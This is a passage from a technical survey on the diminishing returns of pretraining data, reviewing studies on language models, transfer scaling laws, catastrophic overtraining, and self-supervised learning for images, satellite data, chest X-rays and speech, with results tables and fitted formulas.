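| Pretraining words | All of BLiMP | Agreement ("these cats", not "these cat") | Island effects | Quantifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 58.6% | 60.6% | 49.3% | 65.8% |
| 10 million | 72.0% | 90.7% | 50.6% | 61.3% |
| 100 million | 78.4% | 94.4% | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| 1 billion | 81.8% | 95.7% | 66.5% | 67.0% |
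| 30 billion | 85.4% | 97.0% | 80.7% | 69.8% |
| Human judges | 88.6% | 92.2% | 84.9% | 86.6% |

Models learned simple agreement early, since almost every sentence contains examples of it. Island effects are limits on how speakers can form questions, which is why "What did Anna buy bread and?" sounds wrong. Accuracy on island effects rose by 13 points up to 100 million words and by another 19 points after that. These scores don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that 90% of the possible improvement on such long-distance patterns came between 1 million and 100 million words. On quantifiers, such as "more than" and "at least", even RoBERTa-base stayed far below human judges.

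Language understanding needed much more text. For most of the five tasks, scores rose fastest beyond 1 billion words, and only one showed any sign of levelling off at 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues expected scores to keep rising with 10 to 100 times more text. They suggested that these tasks depend on common sense, or that a model needs more text to use a linguistic feature than to represent it.

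The last part of each curve rests on a single model, RoBERTa-base, which had also trained on news and web pages. Some of its advantage may come from this more varied text or from longer training. Zhang and colleagues point to a 2020 study of another model, T5, by Raffel and colleagues, which fixed total training at 34 billion tokens. Models with about 500 million words of unique text did about as well on downstream tasks as models with 34 billion. Some of the apparent need for more text may therefore be a need for more training steps, although later work on generative models found that heavy repetition can be harmful.

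### Pretraining on the task's own text

For some tasks, a model needs no outside text. Gururangan and colleagues had continued training an existing model on a task's own text. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) instead pretrained a model from scratch on the text of the task's training examples, without the labels, and then fine-tuned it on the same examples with labels. They call this self-pretraining.

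Their main model was ELECTRA-small, which has 14 million parameters and learns by detecting words that another network has replaced. They compared self-pretraining with the off-the-shelf ELECTRA-small, which had trained on Wikipedia and books. The ten tasks had between 27 megabytes and 1.4 gigabytes of text, roughly 10 to 500 times less than the off-the-shelf model's training data. As a further comparison, they pretrained models on random samples of Wikipedia of the same size as each task's text. The table shows the scores for six tasks and the average of all ten:

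| Task | No pretraining | Task's own text | Same amount of Wikipedia | Off-the-shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| QQP (questions with the same meaning) | 82.9 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 |
| PAWS (sentences with the same meaning) | 50.0 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 61.9 | 65.3 | 64.4 | 64.6 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 65.5 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 82.3 |
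| Discovery (choosing linking words) | 17.0 | 22.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| Average of all ten | 72.3 | 81.0 | 80.4 | 81.3 |

Self-pretraining won on seven of the ten tasks, but never by more than 0.7 points. It lost by 3.9 points on MNLI and 2.2 on Discovery, so the off-the-shelf model had the higher average. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. On DBPedia, which sorts Wikipedia entries by topic, a model without any pretraining scored 98.6%.

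The Wikipedia samples provide the clearest evidence that most of the outside text was redundant. On average, pretraining on them gave about 90% of the off-the-shelf model's improvement over no pretraining. That figure falls to about 80% without PAWS, where every kind of pretraining raised the score by more than 47 points. Any moderate amount of ordinary text was therefore enough to get most of the benefit of self-supervised training. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this training may teach general habits of language processing, or simply give the network better starting weights for fine-tuning.

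The two models had similar accuracy but hadn't learned all the same things. On QQP, exactly one of them was right on 8.9% of the question pairs. When Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained model twice, exactly one of the two versions was right on only about 5%.

Krishna and colleagues repeated the experiment with RoBERTa-base, which has 110 million parameters, and self-pretraining gave better results than outside text on five of the ten tasks. On all four harder tasks, outside text gave better results with both models, by 3 to 25 points. These tasks involved finding answers in a passage, labelling names, and choosing the most sensible continuation of a description. For example, RoBERTa-base scored 67.2 on the passage questions after self-pretraining and 81.9 after training on Wikipedia and books.

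These results don't show that today's large generative models could do without most of their text. All ten main tasks provide labelled examples for fine-tuning and require a label or rating, while people expect a modern assistant to answer questions on any subject without further training. A model pretrained only on product reviews has no chance to learn chemistry. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3's ability to do tasks without fine-tuning suggests it gained knowledge from its pretraining text. They also say larger models and datasets could change the comparison.

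### When there is already plenty of task data

Pretraining helps most when data for the task is scarce. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured its value by pretraining models on English text and fine-tuning them on different amounts of Python code. They then estimated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without pretraining. They call this the effective data transferred, and it follows the formula

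D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. The formula gives these values for a model with 100 million parameters:

| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Extra Python that pretraining is worth | Total effective data relative to the real amount |
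|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 170 million | 1,700 times |
| 1 million | 250 million | 250 times |
| 10 million | 380 million | 39 times |
| 100 million | 570 million | 6.7 times |
| 1 billion | 870 million | 1.9 times |

When the amount of Python grows tenfold, pretraining is worth only about 1.5 times as many extra characters, so the relative benefit of pretraining shrinks quickly. The last rows may also overstate that benefit, because Hernandez and colleagues fitted the formula only to cases in which a model had no more than about a tenth of the Python it could use. The formula failed with larger amounts.

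Pretraining could do harm when there was enough Python to train on. Models with 1 million parameters reached a lower loss without pretraining once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. The pretrained models didn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of that size could use. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the pretrained weights seem to have become too rigid to adapt. They did little to tune the training settings for this case, and they note that large models might behave differently.

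Making the pretraining data more relevant helped most when Python was scarce. The fitted constants imply that using code in other programming languages for half of the pretraining data made pretraining about four times as valuable with 100,000 characters of Python, and about twice as valuable with a billion.

The formula describes the value of a finished pretraining run, so it doesn't show what further pretraining would add. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted a law that includes the length of pretraining:

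L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

The loss L on the task's text depends on the number of pretraining steps p and the amount of fine-tuning data f, and it cannot fall below E. Longer pretraining reduces one part of the loss above E, but not the part that comes from G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. Only more fine-tuning data can reduce that part.

Barnett fitted the law using 15 checkpoints of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the last of them after about 300 billion tokens. The fitted constants imply that doubling either kind of data from that point would lower the loss above the floor by these amounts:

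| Text for fine-tuning | Transfer gap G | Twice the pretraining | Twice the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 8% | 4% |
| A statistics textbook | 1.31 | 3% | 8% |
| Biographies from an invented world | 2.57 | 0.7% | 8% |

More pretraining is the better choice for the mathematics papers, which resemble papers already in the pretraining data. It barely helps with the biographies, because a language model had just invented their subjects and no pretraining text contains facts about them. Barnett used very small fine-tuning sets and only one model size, and suggests the gap may shrink as models grow.

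### Translation and the match between languages

The amount of task data and the relevance of the pretraining text both matter in translation. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on web text in one or two languages, without repeating any of it. They took checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned them to translate from English into German, French or Romanian.

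They measured the match between the pretraining text and the task with an alignment score:

alignment = P_s × P_t + 0.7 × P_s + 0.8 × P_t

P_s and P_t are the shares of the pretraining text in the source and target languages. For translation from English into French, text that is half English and half French scores 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 1.0, while English text alone scores 0.7. The score depends only on the languages of the text, so it is a crude measure of domain relevance.

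When the score was 1.0, translation quality rose steadily with more pretraining text, following a logarithmic curve. When the score was 0.7 and the fine-tuning dataset was fairly small, quality sometimes fluctuated or fell as pretraining continued. If the fine-tuning dataset was large enough, pretraining brought little or no improvement.

The loss on correct translations kept falling even when the model's own translations got worse, so a developer who looked only at the loss would have concluded that more English text was still helping. One possible reason for the difference is that the loss measures how well a model predicts each word when all the previous words are correct. Quality scores such as BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, are computed on text in which each word depends on the words the model has already generated.

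Isik and colleagues recommend fine-tuning several checkpoints during pretraining and fitting their curve to the translation scores. They advise suspecting a poor match between the text and the task if the scores don't follow the curve. They suggest starting with three checkpoints, but their curve has three constants and can fit almost any three rising scores, so the developer would need more checkpoints to test its predictions.

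### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

In those experiments, more pretraining hurt performance when the text matched the task poorly. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that it can also hurt performance when the text is a broad mixture. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. It performed about as well as a fine-tuned checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

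Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They didn't see it in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but those models had at most about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 in the models where they did see it. Developers sometimes train larger models for much longer. Springer and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter.

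One proposed explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. Researchers tested this with models of 15 million to 90 million parameters, trained on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, had a similar effect.

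Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, express this sensitivity with an approximation:

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved by the weights)² × curvature

Curvature measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their pretrained values. Suppose longer pretraining lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.97 but doubles the curvature, so that the same fine-tuning raises the loss by 0.08 instead of 0.04. The final loss is then 3.05 instead of 3.04, so the extra pretraining has made the fine-tuned model slightly worse.

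Much of the harm comes from models forgetting other abilities rather than failing to learn the new task. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on six tasks, choosing the best learning rate for each. With enough pretraining, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting web text on four of the tasks, but worse at the task they were tuned for on only two. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting, but sometimes the models also learned the task less well.

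Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, conclude that the falling learning rate drives overtraining, rather than the number of tokens alone. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and the researchers found that sensitivity rose as the rate fell. In SmolLM3-3B, sensitivity was steady while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the rate dropped, and forgetting increased at the same point. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

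The OLMo-1B results can't separate these explanations, because the later checkpoints had been trained on more tokens and also had a lower learning rate. But in the small models that Springer and colleagues trained, the learning rate always fell to zero by the end, and the models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. So the number of tokens seems to matter too, at least with the usual training method.

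Watts and colleagues reduced how much fine-tuning raises the pretraining loss by using sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights that still give a low loss after small changes. For models with 60 million parameters trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.1 with this method, compared with 0.5 with the standard one. Models trained this way also kept benefiting from more pretraining at lengths where the standard models had begun to get worse.

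The method roughly doubles the computation for each training step, so Watts and colleagues also tried using it only near the end of training. They took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with the method. After fine-tuning on mathematics, this model forgot 31% less than one given the same extra training with the standard method.

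Developers can also change the fine-tuning stage. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that overtraining does less harm when developers switch gradually from pretraining data to instructions, or keep including some pretraining examples throughout. Another option is to include some of the later training data in pretraining. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models trained this way retained more of what they learned from that data after further fine-tuning on something else.

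## When more unlabelled images and other data stop helping

Unlabelled images, like unlabelled text, lose value as labels accumulate. Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, expressed the benefit of pretraining as a saving in labels. If a pretrained network reaches some accuracy with n labelled images, and the same network without pretraining needs m, the utility of pretraining is

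U(n) = m/n − 1

If a network needs 100 labels with pretraining and 500 without, the utility is 4. A utility of zero means that pretraining saves no labels.

Newell and Deng used computer-generated images of ten kinds of object, such as chairs and cars, so they could produce as many labels as they wanted. They pretrained networks with four self-supervised methods, then fine-tuned them on increasing numbers of labels. The benefit of pretraining was high with few labels but approached zero as labels increased, usually while accuracy was still rising. They concluded that pretraining helps mainly by reducing overfitting, which having plenty of labels also reduces. Pretraining on only an eighth of the unlabelled images made little or no difference to the final accuracy.

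Bridge, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diminishing Returns in Self-Supervised Learning*, give figures for a small network with 5 million parameters. They pretrained it on ImageNet pictures with parts hidden, then fine-tuned it to outline cats and dogs in photographs. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, as a percentage:

| Labelled images | No pretraining | 45,000 unlabelled images | 100,000 | 200,000 |
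|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 43.7 | 52.7 | 55.9 | 57.1 |
| 1,000 | 53.3 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| 2,000 | 56.9 | 61.4 | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| 6,000 | 65.1 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 68.8 |

Pretraining on 200,000 images has an interpolated utility of about 7 with 250 labels and just under 2 with 2,000. The second 100,000 unlabelled images added only about a point, even though the network trained for twice as long on the larger set. Bridge and colleagues suspect that the network was too small to benefit from more images, but they tested only one size.

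### When pretraining lowers accuracy

Pretraining can even lower accuracy when labels are plentiful. In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to find objects in COCO, a collection of 118,000 labelled photographs. Pretraining on ImageNet raised the detection score from 30.7 to 33.3 when they used a fifth of COCO's labels, but lowered it from 44.3 to 43.3 when they used all of them. That pretraining used ImageNet's labels, but self-supervised pretraining also lowered a smaller network's score, from 41.1 to 40.4. Pretraining lowered scores only when Zoph and colleagues strongly altered the COCO photographs during training, for example by rescaling them. With simple flips and crops, pretraining on ImageNet's labels still helped slightly.

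The ImageNet pictures still helped when used another way. Zoph and colleagues trained a detector on COCO, used it to mark objects in the ImageNet pictures, and trained a new detector on both collections. This raised the smaller network's score from 41.1 to 41.9. The unlabelled pictures therefore contained useful information that COCO's labels had not supplied and ordinary pretraining had not extracted. Zoph and colleagues suggest that features learned from ImageNet may discard information about position that a detector needs.

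El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues (2021), in *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?*, instead pretrained networks on the target task's own images. For COCO they made 3,000 passes through the dataset, or about 355 million image views in total. On smaller datasets they stopped at 5,000 passes because training for longer generally did not help, and on very small ones long training led to overfitting. Later researchers cite the work as evidence that a network can learn useful features from a small target dataset.

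### Random subsets of seven image collections

In October 2026, Barseghyan and colleagues tested whether more unlabelled images help when the amount of training stays the same. They used iBOT, a self-distillation method. A student network receives an altered version of an image, such as a crop with changed colours, and learns to match a teacher network's output for a different version. It also learns to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

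The budget is the number of presentations, meaning the number of times the network trains on an image, including repeats. With 200 million presentations, a network makes about four passes over the 51 million images in the Maxar satellite collection, or about 270 passes over a random 1.5% of them.

Barseghyan and colleagues then froze each network and tested its features on several classification tasks. Their main test was nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new image the most common label among the labelled images with the most similar features. These are the results for random subsets compared with the whole pool:

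| Collection | Images in the pool | Effect of using a random subset |
|---|---|---|
| Maxar (satellite) | 51.2 million | 1.5% of the pool scored 3.11 points higher at 200 million presentations |
| SATLAS (satellite) | 11.0 million | 6.25% scored 1.13 points higher at 300 million |
| Ego4D (first-person video) | 38.4 million | 6.25% scored 1.10 points higher at 400 million |
| Waymo (driving) | 5.8 million | Little change |
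| YFCC15M (varied photographs) | 14.8 million | Little change at 400 million if at least 25% remained |
| nuPlan (driving) | 25.5 million | The smallest subsets were slightly worse at large budgets |
| ImageNet (photographs of objects) | 1.28 million | Half the pool scored 4.65 points lower at 100 million |

The number of images does not explain why Maxar and ImageNet differ. The small Maxar subset had 750,000 images and half of ImageNet has 640,000, so after 100 million presentations the networks had trained on each image about 130 and 156 times, respectively. But satellites photograph the same places repeatedly in different seasons and weather, while ImageNet's makers chose pictures to cover 1,000 categories. The tests also differed, as the satellite tasks had at most 45 categories, while the tasks for ImageNet included telling apart 196 car models and 200 bird species.

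The best subset size also depended on the number of presentations during training, and the direction of the effect differed between datasets. Half of ImageNet was 0.93 points better than the whole at 20 million presentations but far worse at 100 million. On Ego4D, the whole pool was best at 50 million, but the 6.25% subset was best at 100 million and 200 million. A short trial run could therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong size.

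Barseghyan and colleagues trained each network only once, so the gains of about one point on SATLAS and Ego4D may be partly due to chance. They also excluded several unstable SATLAS runs, including three of the subset runs at 300 million presentations. The Maxar result is much better supported. The small subset led at every budget from 10 million to 400 million presentations, though some of those runs shared their early training. It also led with a smaller network, a larger one, and DINOv2, another self-distillation method.

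### Why a random subset can win

On Maxar, a random subset beat the whole pool by about as much as selected subsets did. With 50 million presentations, accuracy was 90.2% for the whole pool and 92.0% for a random subset. Subsets of the same size reached 91.9% when chosen to balance different kinds of image, 92.0% when chosen to avoid similar images, and 92.2% when chosen to favour sharp, clean ones.

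Barseghyan and colleagues suggest that a small subset may leave out images that are unhelpful for the tests. But a random subset contains about the same proportion of unhelpful images as the whole pool, so the network spends the same share of its training on them. The subset does have fewer distinct images, and the network sees each one more often.

Redundancy explains why discarding images did so little damage, since a network that has trained on thousands of wheat fields probably learns little from another. But redundancy does not explain why the whole pool gave worse results. Accuracy with the whole Maxar pool peaked at 50 million image presentations, just before the end of the first pass, and fell by 1.6 points by 400 million. Ordinary overfitting probably did not cause this decline, because by then the network trained on the small subset had trained on each image more than 500 times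 and had lost only 0.4 points from its peak.

Repetition may be more useful in self-distillation than in training on text. Each time an image returns, the student gets a new crop and the teacher has changed, so the target is different. Barseghyan and colleagues tested part of this by removing the changes to colour and sharpness. Accuracy at 100 million presentations fell from 92.5% to 89.1%, but accuracy without those changes still rose with more training, from 84.0% at 10 million presentations to 89.7% at 400 million. They kept the cropping, flipping and masking, so the test does not show whether repetition would help without varied views.

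The training settings are another possible cause. Barseghyan and colleagues used the same learning rate and other settings for every subset of a collection. The whole pool might have done better with settings tuned for it.

### Nearest neighbours and logistic regression

Much of the advantage on Maxar disappears with a different test of the same features. Logistic regression can give more weight to the features that matter for a task, while nearest-neighbour classification uses the features as they are. These are the accuracies on Maxar:

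| Presentations | Nearest neighbour: whole pool | Nearest neighbour: 1.5% | Logistic regression: whole pool | Logistic regression: 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 90.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 93.1% |
| 100 million | 89.8% | 92.5% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| 200 million | 89.1% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| 400 million | 88.5% | 92.1% | 93.1% | 93.8% |

At 200 million presentations, the subset's lead was 3.11 points when measured by nearest neighbour but 0.76 by logistic regression. The decline with longer training on the whole pool also disappeared under logistic regression. The network had apparently kept most of the useful information, but its features for different kinds of images had become more alike. The small subset would therefore matter more to a developer who searches for similar images than to one who trains a classifier on the features.

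The choice of test matters less on ImageNet, where the whole pool was also best under logistic regression at 200 million presentations. Smaller subsets were still best on Maxar, SATLAS, Ego4D and YFCC15M.

Neither test shows what would happen after fine-tuning, which changes the features. Newell and Deng found that the method whose features worked best with a linear classifier was consistently less useful after fine-tuning than two other methods.

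### A law for unique images and repetition

The scaling laws for repeated text cannot describe the Maxar result. In the effective-data law, a repeated example is never worth more than a new one, so at a fixed budget a larger pool can never do worse. Barseghyan and colleagues therefore propose a law in which it can:

accuracy = L − A/C^α − D × [ln(1 + U)]^β × [ln(1 + R)]^γ

C is the number of presentations and U is the number of distinct images the network has trained on, both in millions. R is the average number of times it has trained on each image. The first two terms describe how accuracy rises towards a ceiling L with more training. The last term is a penalty that depends on both the number of distinct images and how often they are repeated. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each collection.

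On Maxar, the fitted β is about 3.0 and γ about 1.5, so the penalty depends more strongly on the number of unique images. At 200 million presentations, the penalty is 4.7 points for the whole pool and 0.1 for the 1.5% subset. The law predicts accuracies of 87.2% for the pool and 91.8% for the subset, compared with the measured 89.1% and 92.2%. It correctly predicts that the subset does better but overstates the gap.

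The formula is unreliable far outside the tested range. With the same constants, it predicts an accuracy of almost 92% from a single image shown 200 million times, because it doesn't account for the harm of having too few images.

Barseghyan and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 50 million presentations and tested its predictions on longer ones. They compared it with three older kinds of law and with simplified versions of itself. This table shows the average error in percentage points on the nearest-neighbour test for the new law, a law that uses only the number of presentations, and a version whose penalty depends only on the number of unique images:

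| Collection | Presentations only | Unique images and repetition | Unique images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxar | 1.16 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| SATLAS | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Ego4D | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Waymo | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| nuPlan | 0.28 | 2.00 | 0.28 |
| YFCC15M | 1.29 | 2.24 | 1.45 |
| ImageNet | 5.07 | 9.48 | 3.92 |

With nearest neighbour, the new law predicted better than all three older ones on Maxar, SATLAS and Ego4D, the collections where small subsets did best. With logistic regression, it did so only on Ego4D. The version without repetition predicted better than the full law on five of the seven collections with nearest neighbour, and at least as well on all seven with logistic regression. The results support including the number of unique images in the law, but give little reason to combine it with repetition in this way.

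### Two answers from satellite images

Burgert, Hackel and colleagues (*Rank-based Geographical Regularization*, 2026) found an even earlier plateau in satellite data. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two versions of the same image and different features to different images. They pretrained on subsets of two collections of about 500,000 and one million images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. Average accuracy on six classification tasks stopped rising between 100,000 and 200,000 images, and the size of the network made no significant difference.

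An earlier study compared only two dataset sizes, 100,000 and one million images, so it could not show where a plateau began. Burgert and colleagues argue that satellite images are less varied than ordinary photographs because the Earth's surface and the camera's resolution limit what a satellite can capture.

Much of the area within each image was redundant too. When Burgert and colleagues cropped the images from 264 pixels across to 120, leaving about a fifth of the area, accuracy hardly changed and training took 7 hours instead of 25. Cropping to 60 pixels lowered accuracy slightly.

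Velazquez, Rodriguez López and colleagues (2025), in *EarthView*, had reported the opposite for some tasks. They assembled 15 trillion pixels from several sources, including commercial satellites that can show details one metre across. They trained a masked autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden parts of an image, and fine-tuned it on six tasks. On the harder tasks, performance rose almost linearly with dataset size, and they expected two of these tasks to benefit from even more data.

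The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Burgert and colleagues | Velazquez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Sentinel-2, with details of 10 metres or more | Several sources, some with details of 1 metre or less |
| Training | Contrastive | Reconstructing hidden parts |
| Test | Nearest neighbours, without changing the network | Fine-tuning the whole network |
| Result | Plateau at 100,000 to 200,000 images | Continued gains on some tasks |

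The choice of tasks is a less likely explanation, because both studies used versions of the same land-cover datasets. The training method may matter more. Contrastive learning trains a network to ignore many of the details that differ between two versions of an image. Reconstruction requires the network to predict those details, so new images may remain useful for longer. Burgert and colleagues also describe reconstruction methods as well suited to large archives, though they often need considerable fine-tuning. Neither study compared training methods with everything else kept the same.

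The evidence for continued gains is weaker than the evidence for the plateau. The EarthView model did significantly worse than other pretrained models on the same benchmark, so it had more room to improve. BigEarthNet, a land-cover task and one of the two tasks that seemed to need more data, also showed a large drop in performance during pretraining that Velazquez and colleagues could not explain.

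### Chest X-rays

For medical images, the first question is which unlabelled images are relevant. Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, pretrained networks on about 100,000 images of each of several kinds, then fine-tuned them to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays. The score, called AUC, is the probability that the network ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. Some networks started with random weights and others with weights already trained on ImageNet:

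| Extra pretraining images | Random start | ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.648 | 0.778 |
| Chest X-rays from the target dataset | 0.802 | 0.811 |
| Chest X-rays from another dataset | 0.797 | 0.804 |
| Retina scans | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.757 | 0.761 |

Only the chest X-rays improved the score over pretraining on ImageNet alone. A shared body part was a poor guide to task relevance. CT scans show the same organs as chest X-rays, yet they were less useful than scans of the retina. Pretraining on CT scans after ImageNet lowered the score, perhaps because the network lost some of what it had learned from ImageNet.

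The differences were larger on X-rays from a different source, in Hanoi. The score there was 0.807 with ImageNet pretraining alone, 0.914 after further pretraining on chest X-rays from the second dataset, and 0.770 after further pretraining on CT scans.

Krones also varied the number of chest X-rays, using three self-supervised methods and 300 passes over each dataset:

| Method | 50,000 images | 100,000 | 250,000 |
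|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.732 | 0.761 | 0.786 |
| SiT | 0.759 | 0.766 | 0.782 |
| GMML | 0.777 | 0.792 | 0.801 |

All three methods were still improving at 250,000 images, beyond the point where Burgert and colleagues saw results on satellite images level off. But the number of passes over the data was fixed, so the network also trained five times as long on 250,000 images as on 50,000.

A comparison with the main experiment suggests that the new images themselves helped. In that experiment, GMML made 1,000 passes over 100,000 X-rays from the same dataset, or 100 million presentations, and scored 0.797. In the size test, it made 300 passes over 250,000 images, or only 75 million presentations, and scored higher, at 0.801. The difference is small, and each score comes from a single pretraining run, although Krones fine-tuned each network five times and the scores varied by only 0.002 to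 0.003.

### Speech

More data also helped in an early study of speech. In *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chung, Belinkov and Glass (2020) pretrained models on either 960 or about 6,000 hours of recordings. All three methods they compared benefited from the larger collection, even though it had fewer speakers (1,742 instead of 2,338). Each model made ten passes over its data, so the larger collection also meant about six times as much training.

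A contrastive method, which learns to pick out the true next moment of a recording from a set of false alternatives, used the extra recordings most efficiently. Chung and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could identify speakers from the model's features at 15 points during training. When the false alternatives came from different speakers, the classifier tended to make fewer mistakes as pretraining loss fell (correlation 0.76).

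When the alternatives came from the same recording, the correlation was −0.07. The speaker's identity could not help the model choose between sounds made by the same person, so learning it would not lower the loss. More recordings could lower the loss of such a model without making it better at recognising speakers.
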